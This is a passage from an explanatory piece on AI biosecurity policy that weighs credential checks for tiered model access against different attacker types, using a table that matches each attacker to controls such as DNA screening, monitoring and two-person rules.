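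DNA screening works whichever AI model a person used, including a downloaded one, though it isn't foolproof. Microsoft tested how well screening detects sequences altered by AI tools, and limited access to some of the study's data because the data could help people evade screening.

### Matching the control to the threat

The value of a credential check varies with the kind of attacker a company has in mind:

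| Attacker | What a credential check achieves | More useful controls |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious novice | Keeps almost all of them out of the stronger tier | Task limits on public models, DNA screening |
| Skilled loner without an institution | Keeps out many, along with honest independent researchers | DNA screening, monitoring |
| Insider | Almost nothing, since the credentials are real | Monitoring, two-person rules, repeated suitability checks |
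| Cult or terrorist group | Little, if it has recruited people with real jobs | Task limits for everyone, DNA screening |
| State weapons programme | Little, since the state can vouch for its own scientists | Task limits for everyone, diplomacy and intelligence |
| Criminal hacker | Raises the risk of arrest, except where the police won't cooperate | Account security, monitoring, quick repair of flaws |

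The safeguards on the public model provide most of the protection against novices. Vetting lets the company keep them strict while still giving hospitals, drug companies and security teams the help that the safeguards block. This works whether or not skilled people are kinder than average, as long as the approved group is small and has a real use for the model.

Checking credentials gives the strongest help to experts, the group that includes the most dangerous attackers. A company that worries mainly about those attackers gains little by asking for a better degree or a more famous employer. It would do better to review what approved users do with the model, require a second person for the riskiest work, and refuse to help anyone with the few tasks that could lead to mass deaths.
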